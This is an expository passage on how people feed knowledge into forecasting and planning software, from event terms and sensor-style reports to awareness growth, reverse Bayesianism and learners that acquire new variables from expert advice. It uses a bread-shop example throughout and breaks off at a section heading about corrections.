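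Oakley (2019), in *Bayesian Forecasting and Dynamic Linear Models*, applies West and Harrison's methods to patients recovering from heart surgery. The model uses a level and a slope to forecast each patient's hourly urine output, a sign of how well the kidneys are working. It has no variable for treatments or for the body's recovery from the operation, and either can change the output abruptly. Twelve hours into intensive care, the model predicted severely low output for 7.9% of patients, and 3.1% went on to have it. Oakley thinks that recovery from surgery may explain part of the difference, and that treatments given in response to falling output also contributed. When treatment prevents the low output that the model predicted, the prediction is not much of a failure, but the model has no way to distinguish it from a mistake.

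Oakley compares two models on one series of readings. The model closed to intervention forecasts poorly, and its intervals are of no use to clinicians. The other model, whose variances increase at hour 70, adapts quickly to the new trend.

Software can do some of this without a person. West and Harrison (1986) had already described how to detect and reject outliers automatically and adapt a model to abrupt changes. Oakley also runs four versions of the kidney model side by side, one each for a routine reading, an outlier, a change of level and a change of slope, and updates the probability of each. After a surprising reading at hour 71, the probabilities left it unclear whether the reading was an outlier or the start of a lasting change. The reading at hour 72 made this clear, but a nurse who knew what had happened to the patient might have been able to tell an hour earlier.

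### A term for the storm

An *event term* is a variable added to a model to carry the effect of a named event. It keeps the storm's effect separate from ordinary demand:

$$y_t = \mu + \beta x_t + \varepsilon_t$$

The variable $x_t$ is 1 on stormy days and 0 on all others, and $\beta$ is the storm's effect. Suppose the shopkeeper knows that the shop's ordinary level is 100 and that daily noise has a standard deviation of 10. Before the storm, the shopkeeper estimates $\beta$ at −50 with a standard deviation of 20, so the forecast for day one is 50.

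Demand actually falls by 60. The software combines her estimate with this observation, weighting each by the inverse of its variance:

$$\hat\beta = \frac{-50/20^2 \;-\; 60/10^2}{1/20^2 + 1/10^2} = -58$$

The forecast for day two is therefore 42. After another fall of 60, the estimate becomes −58.9, with a standard deviation of 6.7. On day three somebody sets $x_t$ back to 0, and the forecast returns to 100.

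In practice the level is uncertain too, so each residual adjusts both estimates according to how uncertain they are. With the variances from the dynamic linear model, day one's residual of −10 would lower the estimated level by 0.8 loaves and the estimated storm effect, which is much less certain, by 7.4. The remaining 1.8 would count as noise.

This table shows the orders that each route produces, to the nearest loaf:

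| Route | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Actual demand* | *40* | *40* | *100* | *100* |
| No input | 100 | 82 | 69 | 79 |
| Override on days 1 and 2 | 50 | 40 | 69 | 79 |
| Exclusion of days 1 and 2 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Override and exclusion | 50 | 40 | 100 | 100 |
| Intervention on the level, reversed before day 3 | 50 | 42 | 91 | 98 |
| Event term | 50 | 42 | 100 | 100 |

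In this storm, an override with exclusion works as well as an event term. The event term is better for the next storm, because the software has stored an estimate of −59. The shopkeeper will still have to set $x_t$ to 1, but the forecast will then be 41 without her having to guess a number. The standard deviation of 6.7 is too small for a new storm, because it comes from two days of one storm, and the next could be milder or fall on a Saturday.

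Statisticians have long used event terms to measure the effects of past events. The standard reference is *Intervention Analysis with Applications to Economic and Environmental Problems*, in which Box and Tiao (1975) studied smog in Los Angeles and changes in the consumer price index. Their "intervention" is the event whose effect they want to measure, not a change a person makes to the model.

Box and Tiao describe the effect with a *difference equation*, in which each value depends on earlier ones. A simple example is

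$$e_t = \delta\, e_{t-1} + \beta x_t$$

where $e_t$ is the effect on day $t$ and $x_t$ is 1 only on the day the event begins. If $\delta$ is 0, the effect is gone the next day. If $\delta$ is 1, it is permanent. Values in between make it fade, as the fall in air travel after the attacks of September 2001 did over the following months. Later work such as *Power Computations for Intervention Analysis* distinguishes a pulse, a step and a ramp, which are a brief effect, a lasting one and one that keeps growing.

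They also use difference equations for the noise, because a slow drift can look like the effect of an event. Suppose demand drops on a known date and stays down, and the shop has 100 days of records on each side. If the noise is independent from day to day around a fixed level, the shop can estimate the drop with a standard error of 1.4 loaves. If ordinary demand also drifts, as in the dynamic linear model above, the standard error is about 8.5 loaves. Another year of records would hardly improve the estimate, because only the days close to the drop help separate it from the drift.

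The noise model can be hard to choose. In a worked example, the statistical software company SAS fits an intervention model to the smog data and reports that one of the noise parameters depends considerably on the fitting method. The event is another column in the data table.

### Reports as sensor readings

A system can also treat a person's report as a reading from an imperfect sensor. To do this, it needs a variable for the thing reported and a *likelihood*, which is the probability of the report given each possible state of the world.

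Suppose that the shop's model has a storm variable, and that one day in ten is stormy. The shopkeeper types "storm" on 90% of the evenings before a storm and on 2% of other evenings. When she does, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{storm}\mid\text{report}) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.02 \times 0.9} \approx 0.83$$

If demand is 40 loaves in a storm and 100 otherwise, the average forecast is 50. Her silence is also informative, because on an evening when she types nothing, the probability of a storm falls from 10% to about 1%.

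The calculation goes wrong if the model has no storm variable and the software treats the shopkeeper's report as a second opinion on tomorrow's sales. *Time series forecasts and extra-model information* (1989) combines a time series model's forecasts with field reports and similar material that a forecaster can't include directly in the model. Forecasters often combine two forecasts by weighting each by the inverse of its variance. If the shopkeeper expects to sell 50 loaves, give or take 20, and the dynamic linear model forecasts 100 with a standard deviation of 12, the weighted average is 87 loaves.

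That is a bad order for a stormy day. The software's figure of 12 is correct only for ordinary days, and her report is evidence that tomorrow won't be one. When she entered the same belief as an intervention on the level, the forecast was 50. The weighted average is reasonable only if both standard deviations allow for the same possibilities, and only hers allows for the storm.

### Sketching a place for a robot

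In *HARPS*, Burks, Ray and colleagues (2021) designed a system in which a person can report on places that the robot's map doesn't show. In their simulation, a drone must find and intercept a target that travels by road or on foot. The drone has a camera and a rough map. A human operator watches other cameras around the area and can offer information or answer questions.

The drone's software represents its uncertainty about the target as a cloud of possible positions, each with a weight. It updates the weights with

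$$p(s \mid o_r, o_h) \propto p(s)\, p(o_r \mid s)\, p(o_h \mid s)$$

where $s$ is the state, meaning the positions of the drone and the target, $o_r$ is the drone's own reading and $o_h$ is what the operator reports. The formula can multiply the two likelihoods because Burks and colleagues assume that, for any given state, the errors of the drone's sensor and the operator's errors are independent.

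The operator might see the target beside a pond that isn't on the map. She draws around the pond on the screen and types "Pond". The software reduces her outline to a simple polygon. In one example, it starts with 661 points, finds the 21 that form the outer boundary, and cuts those down to four corners. It then uses the corners to construct a likelihood for each of five descriptions: near the pond, or north, south, east or west of it. The boundaries between descriptions are gradual, so a spot to the north-east has some probability of being described as "north" and some of "east".

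She can now report that the target is north of the pond, and positions to the north gain weight. A negative report also helps. In a simplified version, suppose the target is equally likely to be in any of the five areas and the operator answers yes-or-no questions correctly 90% of the time. If she says it is not north of the pond, the probability that the target is in the northern area falls from 20% to just under 3%.

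Each sketch also adds questions the drone can ask the person. After the person sketches "Pond", for example, the drone can ask whether the target is south of it. The planning software accounts for the chance that the person won't answer. It deducts one point for asking a question and awards 100 for catching the target.

The software describes the operator by how often she is right and how often she responds. Both rates are fixed in advance rather than learned, which leaves little protection against a person who is less reliable than expected. The software also treats every wrong answer as equally likely, so confusing east with north-east counts as no more likely than confusing east with west. Burks and colleagues acknowledge that other error models might be more realistic.

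Many planning methods work out a complete policy beforehand, so they can't adjust when a sketch changes the model in the middle of a search. HARPS plans one step at a time from the current cloud of positions and the latest model, so each sketch affects only later steps. In an experiment by Burks and colleagues, a drone helped by human operators caught moving targets at, on average, twice the rate of a drone working alone.

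The software keeps the pond's label, shape and likelihood, so the operator can refer to it for the rest of the search. But the pond is a new way to describe a position, and the model already had a variable for position. The designers had also included a variable for whether the target was on the road or on foot. If the operator sees a helicopter landing to pick the target up, she can circle and label the helicopter, but the drone's model of how targets move will still contain only driving and walking.

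### Text written at the scene

The operator in HARPS has to put her reports into a fixed form. Paterson, Calinescu and colleagues at the University of York tried to use whatever people at the scene wrote (*Using Unstructured Data to Improve the Continuous Planning of Critical Processes*, 2019). Their system, COPE, plans an evacuation and revises the plan as Twitter posts arrive.

Domain experts first build a model of the region's towns and roads, with estimates of how long each stretch takes and how likely it is to go wrong. A language classifier then searches the posts for gunshots, earthquakes and floods, and assigns a confidence between 0 and 1 to anything it finds. Rules that the experts wrote in advance translate the event into new parameters. One rule raises by 30% the probability that travellers will have to turn back. The planner then searches for routes with the best trade-offs between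 the chance of arriving and the time taken, and a person chooses one. One pair of plans offered a 54% chance of success in 27 hours or a 58% chance in 84 hours.

Paterson and colleagues tested COPE on an invented country, where a team was travelling to a ship that would take them out of the country. They fed it real posts about an earthquake in California, a shooting in Manhattan and floods in Colorado, after replacing the place names with invented ones and mixing in ordinary posts. COPE detected all three events and produced new routes each time. Planning took 45 seconds for the basic map.

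This was a preliminary test of work in progress, and it contained only events of the types that the classifier could recognise. A post about a bridge closed by striking toll collectors would contain the information the planner needed, but the system had no category for it and no rule for which parameters to change. A modern language model could recognise a far wider range of events, but somebody would still have to decide how a strike should change the parameters.

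After an event, COPE keeps the changed travel times and risks. It is an automated form of intervention on parameters. The experts decide beforehand how each type of report will change them, and people at the scene trigger the change, possibly without knowing the system exists.

In *Towards Self-Adaptive Disaster Management Systems*, Johnson, Cámara and colleagues describe a related design for Auckland. It represents clinics, hospitals and the routes between them as a network, and each site has a list of supplies it needs. Reports can change the network as well as the quantities. In one scenario, clinic staff report that they have 20 units of medical supplies and that heavy casualties have raised the requirement from 50 units to 70. The system calculates a shortage of 50 units and plans to send 20 from one site and 30 from another. In a second scenario, first responders set up a new emergency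 station. The system adds the station to the network, with routes to two existing sites, and calculates which supplies it lacks.

The new station remains on the map, and the planner can send supplies to it or through it like any other site. As with the pond in HARPS, this is possible because the designers had already defined what a site is, and the responders added another one. The design is a concept with worked examples and has not been used in a disaster.

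### Limits on what the system may do

Finally, a person can leave the system's estimates alone and reduce its choices. The software still picks the action that its model rates best, but only from those that remain allowed:

$$a^* = \arg\max_{a \,\in\, A \setminus F} \; \text{value}(a)$$

where $A$ is the set of possible actions and $F$ is the set that the person has forbidden. The shopkeeper might cap orders at 50 loaves for two days. If an underpass floods, the people running a fleet of delivery robots might draw a line around it on the map, and the robots' route planners would look for another way. HARPS allows something similar, since a sketch can carry information about how the drone and the target may move through an area.

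A limit is useful when a person knows what the system mustn't do but can't quantify the event. For example, a person can bar a route planner from using a flooded underpass without estimating the depth of the water or its effect on travel time. The model can still rate the underpass as the fastest route, because the planner is no longer allowed to choose it.

The cap on bread would reduce the waste to 10 loaves on each stormy day. But the learner would still update on the low sales, as it does after an override, so the forecast for day three would still be 69. To prevent that, the shopkeeper would have to suspend learning as well as ordering.

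The software keeps the limit until it expires or somebody removes it. Suppose she forgets to remove it for a week after the storm. Customers want 100 loaves a day, the shop stocks 50, and a till that records only sales shows 50 every day. By the time she removes the limit, the forecast has fallen to 52.

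## Can a system gain a new variable from what it is told?

Somebody had to add the bread shop's storm variable by hand, and the drone's operator could add a pond only because the designers had provided for sketches of places. A more capable system would add the storm variable itself, after hearing from the shopkeeper that storms matter. It would have to assign probabilities to a possibility it had never considered, and it would need a way to find out that a variable was missing. Philosophers and economists have worked mostly on assigning the probabilities, and computer scientists mostly on finding missing variables.

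### Why Bayes' rule can't add a possibility

Suppose that the shop's software has a weather variable with two values, fine with a probability of 0.8 and rain with a probability of 0.2. When a Bayesian learner finds out that $A$ is true, it replaces the probability of every other proposition $B$ with

$$P_{\text{new}}(B) = P(B \mid A) = \frac{P(A \text{ and } B)}{P(A)}$$

Philosophers call this *conditionalisation*. It works only if $A$ and $B$ are both already on the learner's list. "Storm" isn't, so there is no number to put into the formula. A programmer could add storms to the list with a probability of zero, but then the numerator for "storm" would be zero whatever $A$ was. And if the shopkeeper reported that tomorrow would be neither fine nor rainy, the software would have to divide zero by zero.

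Steele and Stefánsson split conditionalisation into two parts in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*. The learner becomes certain of what it has learned, and its probabilities conditional on that fact stay the same. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey relaxed the first part, so that a learner can raise the probability of rain from 0.2 to 0.6 after hearing an unreliable forecast. Like standard conditionalisation, his version only moves probability among possibilities the learner already considers.

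*Reverse Bayesianism*, by the economists Karni and Vierø (2010), describes the Bayesian learner's universe as one that can only shrink, because discoveries can remove possibilities but not add them. The paper sets out to model the opposite process, *awareness growth*, the addition of a new possibility, variable or action to those an agent can reason about. In one of its examples, doctors during the French attempt to build the Panama Canal stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants out, and mosquitoes carrying yellow fever bred in the bowls. The doctors knew about the water and the fever but had not thought of a connection between them. If they had been Bayesian learners who gave that connection a probability of zero, no evidence could have raised that probability.

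A designer might try to avoid the problem by reserving some probability for "something else" from the start. Steele and Stefánsson doubt that this category is well defined. It covers everything that could happen apart from fine weather and rain, so the learner would need a grasp of all the possibilities, which it lacks. They admit that this objection may be too strong, since people have beliefs about plenty of things they can't define precisely.

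In *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, de Canson argues that the case against such catch-all categories fails, and that becoming aware of something means learning to draw finer distinctions. The shop's software might start with probabilities of 0.72 for fine weather, 0.18 for rain and 0.10 for something else. When it is told about storms, it would divide the 0.10 between storms and whatever remains. This avoids dividing by zero, but somebody still has to decide how much of the 0.10 to assign to storms.

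### Keeping the old ratios

Karni and Vierø's answer is that a new possibility should take probability from the old ones in proportion to what each already has. If $P$ is the probability before the discovery and $P^{+}$ the probability after it, then for any two old possibilities $A$ and $B$,

$$\frac{P^{+}(A)}{P^{+}(B)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)}$$

They call this *reverse Bayesianism*. If the shop's software gives storms a probability of 0.1, fine weather falls from 0.8 to 0.72 and rain from 0.2 to 0.18, so fine weather is still four times as likely as rain. The name fits because conditionalisation would undo the change. If the software later learned that tomorrow wouldn't be stormy, it would divide 0.72 and 0.18 by 0.9 and get back to 0.8 and 0.2.

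Karni and Vierø derive the rule from assumptions about how people choose. They define a state of the world by the consequence each available act would have. Suppose the shopkeeper can buy bread from the bakery or bake it herself, and either could end in a profit or a loss. With two acts and two possible consequences, there are four states. If she discovers a third consequence, such as a flooded stockroom, there are $3^2 = 9$ states, and the probabilities of the old four all shrink by the same proportion to make room for the five new ones. If she instead discovers a third act, such as selling bread online, there are $2^3 = 8$ states. Each old state splits in two, and the two parts share its probability.

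The main assumption is that a discovery doesn't change a person's preferences when they consider only the old states. Someone who would rather bet on fine weather than on rain should still prefer that bet after hearing about storms, if they consider only fine weather and rain.

The rule doesn't determine the probability of a storm. The software could use 0.01 or 0.50 instead of 0.10 and still keep fine weather four times as likely as rain. The shopkeeper or the weather records have to supply that probability, along with an estimate of how a storm affects sales.

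### When the discovery changes the old odds

Keeping the ratio is reasonable in the weather example because the existence of storms is no reason to think fine weather more or less likely relative to rain. Steele and Stefánsson give examples in which a discovery should change the ratio between old possibilities. In one, a person sees their partner, who is supposed to be working late, enter their best friend's house, and concludes that the two are having an affair. Then another friend suggests that the two might be planning a surprise birthday party. Because a party would explain the visit innocently, an affair becomes less likely relative to an ordinary friendship, whereas reverse Bayesianism would keep that ratio fixed.

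The same thing can happen in the shop. Suppose that after a week of poor sales, the software compares two hypotheses that it had considered equally likely. Either demand has fallen permanently, in which case such a week had a 40% chance, or demand is unchanged, in which case it had a 10% chance. The odds are now four to one that demand has fallen. Then the software learns about storms. Say there was a 30% chance of a storm that week, and that a storm would have produced such sales under either hypothesis. The two chances become

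$$0.7 \times 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.58 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.7 \times 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.37$$

and the odds fall to about 1.6 to one. If the software kept the old ratio, it would be far too confident that the shop was losing customers.

In another of Steele and Stefánsson's examples, a cinemagoer becomes aware of a finer distinction rather than an extra possibility. The cinemagoer wonders whether tonight's foreign film is a thriller or a comedy, and then realises that the difficulty of the language matters too. The cinema's owner is simple-minded and has probably chosen a film with easy language. The cinemagoer associates easy language with thrillers, so a thriller now seems more likely, although they have learned no new fact about the film.

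A defender of reverse Bayesianism could reply that the cinemagoer had reasoned badly before, since the owner's character was already known. Steele and Stefánsson answer that the cinemagoer couldn't have drawn the conclusion without the idea of language difficulty, which connects the owner to the film. A defender could also divide the change into two steps, in which the discovery preserves the old ratios and ordinary learning then changes them. Steele and Stefánsson find this artificial, because nothing happens after the discovery to explain the further learning.

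This last objection is weaker for a machine that has kept its records. In the example of the poor week, the software can add storms to its model and then apply Bayes' rule to that week's sales again. Reapplying the rule needs no new evidence, but the software can't do it if it has stored its conclusions and deleted the sales figures.

*Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes* (Mahtani, 2020) raises a harder problem with two examples. In one, a guest in a flat hears someone singing in the shower and assigns a probability of 0.5 to the singer being the landlord and 0.5 to it being Bob, a tenant. Then it occurs to the guest that there might be another tenant. The landlord and Bob should remain equally likely, so the new probabilities might be 0.4 each, with 0.2 for the other tenant. The probability that the singer is a tenant would then rise from 0.5 to 0.6.

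The other example is a fair coin. A person believes that the tails side always shows a lion, and then discovers that some coins show Stonehenge there instead. The probability of heads should stay at 0.5. Only the probability of a lion should fall, perhaps to 0.4, which leaves 0.1 for Stonehenge.

Both examples start with the same probabilities and logical structure, but the discovery should raise the probability that a tenant is singing in one and leave the probability of tails unchanged in the other. No rule that uses only the old probabilities can produce both results. Reverse Bayesianism, applied to every pair of propositions, fails in both cases. "Bob is singing" and "a tenant is singing" started with equal probabilities, so they would have to stay equal, which leaves zero probability that the other tenant is singing.

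Steele and Stefánsson had proposed applying the rule only to pairs of propositions that the discovery gives no evidence about. Mahtani shows that the restricted rule still gives the wrong answer for the coin. Heads and the lion would have to remain equally likely, so giving Stonehenge any probability would make heads less likely than tails.

Mahtani's explanation is that people have attitudes even to possibilities that have never consciously occurred to them. A first-time visitor to what looks like a shared flat would be only mildly surprised to meet another tenant, while a close friend who had often stayed there would be astonished. Mahtani thinks such differences help determine how a person's probabilities should change.

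The shop's software has no such background, so the person who tells it about storms also has to explain how they relate to the weather it already tracks. If storms are a third kind of weather, the probabilities of fine weather, rain and storms become 0.72, 0.18 and 0.10. But if the software has been counting storms as rain, fine weather should stay at 0.8, and rain's 0.2 should be split into 0.10 for rain and 0.10 for storms. The software can't determine from its own numbers which is right.

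Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, responds to Mahtani by separating how the set of possibilities changes from how to assign probabilities to the new set. He argues that we need a theory of how the set changes before we can state a rule, such as reverse Bayesianism, for assigning the probabilities. In the shop, this would mean settling whether a storm is a kind of rain before choosing any numbers. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) have extended the original theory to discoveries that rule out some of the old possibilities. But there is no agreed rule. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew writes that his field has a well-developed account of how to respond to new evidence but no satisfactory one for new possibilities.

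### Searching for missing actions

These rules apply once the new possibility has arrived. Halpern, Rong and Saxena (2010), in *MDPs with Unawareness*, asked whether a decision maker could search for possibilities it doesn't know about. They used *Markov decision processes*, which describe repeated decisions with a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and the reward for each move. In their version, the decision maker knows only some of the actions at first but realises that others may exist.

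The decision maker also has a special *explore* action, which uses up a turn, leaves the state as it was, and sometimes reveals a new action. The chance of success is $D(j,t)$, where $j$ is the number of actions still to be found and $t$ counts the attempts since the last discovery, including the current one. The chance rises with $t$ when someone feels for the power button on a new phone, because each attempt leaves less surface to check. It can fall when a mathematician looks for a proof, because they may grow more doubtful that one exists. It stays the same in a random search through a fixed set of options.

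Halpern and colleagues work through a case with one missing action and $D(1,t) = 1/(t+1)^2$. The probability that the action is still undiscovered after $t$ attempts is

$$\prod_{i=1}^{t}\left(1 - \frac{1}{(i+1)^2}\right) = \frac{t+2}{2(t+1)}$$

which never falls to one half, however long the search continues. This table compares it with two other discovery rates:

| Attempts | $D = 1/(t+1)^2$ | $D = 1/(t+1)$ | $D = 0.05$ |
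|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 50% | 95% |
| 9 | 55% | 10% | 63% |
| 99 | 50.5% | 1% | 0.6% |
| 999 | 50.05% | 0.1% | practically 0 |

The sum $D(1,1) + D(1,2) + D(1,3) + \dots$ separates the first column from the others. If this sum is finite and no single attempt is certain to succeed, there is always some chance that the search will never find a valuable action. No algorithm can then guarantee near-optimal behaviour, even if the decision maker knows that exactly one action is missing and what reward it would bring. If the sum is infinite, Halpern and colleagues' algorithm, URMAX, can learn to behave near-optimally.

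The time this takes depends on how quickly the sum grows. If it grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of attempts, URMAX runs in polynomial time, meaning that the time rises as a fixed power of the size of the problem and the reliability required. In the middle column of the table, for example, cutting the risk of failure tenfold takes about ten times as many attempts. If the sum grows only like the logarithm of that logarithm, the time rises exponentially with the reliability required.

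The decision maker usually can't tell whether anything is left to find, so URMAX needs a rule for when to stop. It explores each state until the chances of discovery on each attempt add up to $\ln(4N/\delta)$, where $N$ is the number of states and $\delta$ is the acceptable risk of failure. With 100 states and a 5% risk, this takes 180 attempts in each state if the chance of discovery stays at 0.05, and about 12,200 if the chance on attempt $t$ is $1/(t+1)$.

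Halpern and colleagues give learning to fly a helicopter as an example where searching is practical. A programmer can divide the possible control inputs into a finite set, and a random search of that set has a constant chance of success. They advise robot designers to have engineers create the actions by hand if the discovery rate is too low.

Their results help less with storms. URMAX needs the discovery rate as an input, and nobody knows how often a bread-ordering program would discover weather as a possible variable. Halpern and colleagues also treat missing states as a minor difficulty, because their decision maker recognises a new state on reaching it. The shop's software wouldn't recognise one, because the evening before a storm looks like any other evening in its sales record.

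### Learning a variable from conflicting advice

*Reasoning about Unforeseen Possibilities During Policy Learning* (Innes, Lascarides and colleagues, 2018) begins with the example of a barley farm. After several harvests, a program has learned which seed and fertiliser seem to work best. Then one year many of the crops are deformed. A neighbouring farmer explains that a fungus spreads in hot weather and that fungicide is the best protection. The program had no variable for fungus and no action for spraying, and it was unlikely to discover either by planting more barley.

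One could instead give a program an unlimited supply of unnamed hidden states and let it use as many as the data require. Innes and Lascarides reject this approach in *Learning Factored Markov Decision Processes with Unawareness* (2019) for two reasons. Existing methods of that kind can't incorporate a new action, and the program can't ask an expert about an unnamed state or use it to explain a decision.

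Unlike the 2018 system, which makes one decision at a time, the 2019 system handles sequences of decisions in which several variables describe each state. The next value of each variable depends on the action and on a few current variables, called its *parents*. The system has to learn each variable's parents, how actions change the variables, and which variables affect the reward.

The learner does this with help from an expert who knows the true problem completely but doesn't know what the learner believes. The expert speaks up only if enough time has passed since her last advice and a better action was available. The learner's recent results must also have fallen short of the optimum by more than a set tolerance, or its current attempt must have gone on too long. She then tells the learner that another action would have been better "in the last step".

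She is vague on purpose, because a full description of the last step might include dozens of variables that the learner lacks, and one using only the variables they share could be false. "After ordinary sales, order 50 loaves," for example, would be bad advice on most days. She instead says, "In the last step, 50 would have been better," which is short and true.

For example, the bread shop's software might order 100 loaves one Monday evening after ordinary recent sales. A storm comes, and afterwards the shopkeeper tells the software that 50 would have been better. The software permanently stores the conclusion that ordering 50 is possible and is better than ordering 100 in at least one situation with sales like Monday's. It also stores a provisional conclusion that 50 is better *whenever* recent sales look like Monday's.

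A few weeks later, recent sales look the same as before, so the software follows the advice and orders 50. The weather is fine and the shop runs out of bread. This time the shopkeeper says 100 would have been better.

The software's variables had the same values on both evenings, so the two pieces of advice conflict. Innes and Lascarides assume that the expert is never wrong, which means that the evenings must have differed in some way that the software has no variable for. The software therefore prompts the shopkeeper to name a variable that differed between the evenings. She answers that a storm was coming on one of them. She has to name only one difference, even if there were others. The software drops its provisional conclusion, keeps the permanent one, and adds the storm to its variables.

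Rewards can also reveal a missing variable. If two states look identical to the learner but bring different rewards, it asks which other variable affects the reward. This inference relies on Innes and Lascarides's assumption that a fully described state always brings the same reward. If rewards also varied by chance, a difference would not prove that a variable was missing.

### Fitting the new variable in

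The learner now has to decide what the new variable, $Z$, influences. Before the discovery, it had a probability for each possible set of parents, given its data $D$. It turns these old results into new starting probabilities:

$$P'(\text{Pa}) = \begin{cases} (1-\rho)\; P(\text{Pa} \mid D) & \text{if } Z \text{ is not in Pa} \\ \rho\; P(\text{Pa without } Z \mid D) & \text{if } Z \text{ is in Pa} \end{cases}$$

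Here Pa is a set of parents for one of the old variables, and $\rho$ is a number below 0.5 that makes the learner favour simpler explanations. Innes and Lascarides set $\rho$ to 0.1.

Suppose the shop's software assigns a probability of 0.9 to the explanation that tomorrow's sales depend only on yesterday's, and 0.1 to the explanation that they also depend on last week's. After the software is told about storms, it splits each explanation into a version without storms and a version with them. The 0.9 becomes 0.81 and 0.09, and the 0.1 becomes 0.09 and 0.01. Each pair adds up to the original probability, so the ratio between the two explanations is still nine to one.

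This program uses reverse Bayesianism, so the counterexamples apply to it. Storms might be the real reason last week's sales had seemed to matter, in which case the nine-to-one ratio should change. But the formula supplies only starting probabilities, which later observations can correct.

The learner's old data is harder to use because it doesn't record whether a storm was coming. The learner could estimate the missing values, but that would require repeated passes through its entire history. It could use the old data only to judge explanations that leave out storms, but such comparisons tend to favour whichever explanation is tested on less data. Innes and Lascarides therefore discard the old counts and convert the old model's predictions into a small number of imaginary observations. A setting called $K$ determines how much weight these carry against later real observations.

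With the old counts gone, the learner can't reinterpret a week of poor sales as the result of a storm. Little is lost on a farm where nobody tested past harvests for fungus. A shop could often do better by looking up the weather on any past date, filling in the new column and retraining the model.

Innes and Lascarides prove that the learner's average shortfall from the best possible results eventually settles below the expert's tolerance. The learner can start with any subset of the true variables and actions, but no false ones. The theorem also requires that the best policy always eventually finishes the task, and that each variable changes the best action in at least one situation.

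### Coffee, widgets and an umbrella

Innes and Lascarides tested the method on two simulated problems. In Coffee Robot, a robot has to buy coffee from a café and bring it to its owner. It gets wet if it goes out in the rain without an umbrella. The full problem has six yes-or-no variables and four actions, which make 256 combinations of state and action. The robot starts with only one action, moving, and one variable, whether its owner has coffee. It has no concept of rain and doesn't know that it can buy coffee.

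Factory has 14 variables and 14 actions, which make 774,144 combinations. The learner has to shape, paint and connect two widgets. Bolting them produces high-quality goods and gluing them produces low-quality ones, and the reward is higher when the quality matches what customers want. At the start, the learner can bolt, glue and use two drills, and its only variable is whether the widgets are connected.

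The learner chose a random action 10% of the time. Innes and Lascarides averaged 50 runs of 1,000 steps for Coffee Robot and 20 runs of 10,000 steps for Factory. For comparison, they ran a version of the learner that erased what it had learned about the effects of actions and the values of states whenever it discovered something.

In both problems, the learner that kept its old results learned the optimal policy. The learner that restarted also learned it in Coffee Robot, but was slower in both problems. Keeping old results therefore saves time, even though they come from a model with missing variables.

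The expert's tolerance also mattered. Innes and Lascarides used 0.1 as the standard setting and also tried 0.01 and 0.5. With the most tolerant expert, the robot learned to deliver coffee but typically never learned that it could pick up an umbrella. The expert knew about the umbrella, but staying dry adds only a little to the reward, so the robot did well enough without it that her instructions did not lead her to mention it. The final policy was only marginally worse. In Factory, where the learner had more to discover, tolerance had a larger effect on how quickly it improved.

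A similar rule could keep a shopkeeper from mentioning storms. Suppose one two-day storm a year wastes 120 loaves. That averages about a third of a loaf a day, so a shopkeeper who tolerates an average loss of one loaf a day might never mention it. Averaging works well for the umbrella, since getting wet is a small nuisance each time, but it works badly for rare events that cause large losses. A designer could add a rule that the expert should also speak up after any single large loss.

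### What the expert has to know

The method depends heavily on an expert who is infallible, cooperative and fully informed. If 5% of her advice is wrong, about one pair of messages in ten will contain an error. Some of these errors will create conflicts where no variable is missing, and the learner will still ask which variable differed. The weather, the date and the song on the radio probably all did, so she can give a truthful answer that has nothing to do with bread. The learner never removes a variable it has added. It may eventually learn that the song has no effect, but a false "permanent" conclusion will stay.

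An honest shopkeeper can cause the same trouble by judging with hindsight. Innes and Lascarides's expert compares the *expected* results of two actions, so she wouldn't criticise a sensible order that turned out badly by chance. A shopkeeper who sees ten unsold loaves might say that ordering 90 would have been better, and a week later, after running out, that 110 would have been. The two comments conflict, although the days differ only by random variation in the number of customers. To give the advice that the method requires, the shopkeeper would need to know the best order for every situation in advance, and would then have little need for the software.

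Innes and Lascarides name fallible experts as a subject for future work. The learner could ask about a missing variable only after several conflicts of the same kind. It would then make fewer false discoveries but take longer to discover variables that really are missing, which is a serious drawback if storms come once a year.

The expert and the learner also communicate in a fixed formal language, so the learner never has to interpret ordinary speech. When the expert names a variable that is new to the learner, such as the storm, the learner can use it immediately because the people who built the simulation already defined it and its possible values. In a real shop, somebody would have to explain to the program what counts as a storm and whether a weak one is different from a strong one.

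The advice also comes after the event. In the example, the shop wastes bread in a storm and then runs out on a fine day before the software prompts the shopkeeper for advice. If the shopkeeper could type "storms matter" beforehand, the shop would avoid both mistakes, but the method doesn't accept that kind of message.

Finally, the learner can observe a variable's value as soon as it hears of the variable. A simulated robot that has just learned about rain can do this, but in a shop without a weather feed, the shopkeeper would still have to report each storm, as she does with an event term.

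## Do people's corrections improve decisions?

So far, the shopkeeper's corrections have worked because she was right about the storm. Real people are sometimes wrong, and they also correct forecasts when nothing unusual is happening.

The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the best-known argument for corrections in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). A formula predicts from a few facts about a man that he will go to the cinema tonight, but an observer knows that he has just broken his leg. The observer should overrule the formula, even if it has an excellent record. Broken legs are so rare that the data behind the formula may not include one, but anybody can work out that a man who has just broken his leg probably won't go to the cinema. Forecasters now call such facts *broken-leg cues*. Onkal-Atay, Thomson and Pollock, in *Judgmental Forecasting*, describe them as unusual information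 that matters to a prediction but that nobody can model.

Meehl, Robyn Dawes and David Faust also argued, in *Clinical versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), that clinicians who are free to overrule a formula find too many broken-leg exceptions, so they make more wrong changes than right ones.

Suppose a formula makes 100 yes-or-no predictions and gets 80 right. A person overrules 30 of them, including 12 of the formula's 20 mistakes. The other 18 were correct, so accuracy falls from 80% to 74% even though the person caught most of the errors. Overruling improves accuracy only if more than half of the overruled predictions were wrong. Because this formula is wrong only 20% of the time, the person needs evidence that raises the chance of a mistake above 50%. A broken leg easily does that, but a hunch that the man looks tired probably doesn't.

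Formulas tend to beat clinicians in direct comparisons. Aegisdottir, Cook and colleagues (2006) combined 67 studies of predictions by mental health practitioners, drawn from 56 years of research. In the most stringent group of studies, statistical methods were 13% more accurate. But these studies compared people with formulas, and a person who is less accurate overall may still know about the broken leg. The better evidence on corrections comes from companies where software makes a forecast and people then change it.

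### Sixty thousand forecasts from four companies

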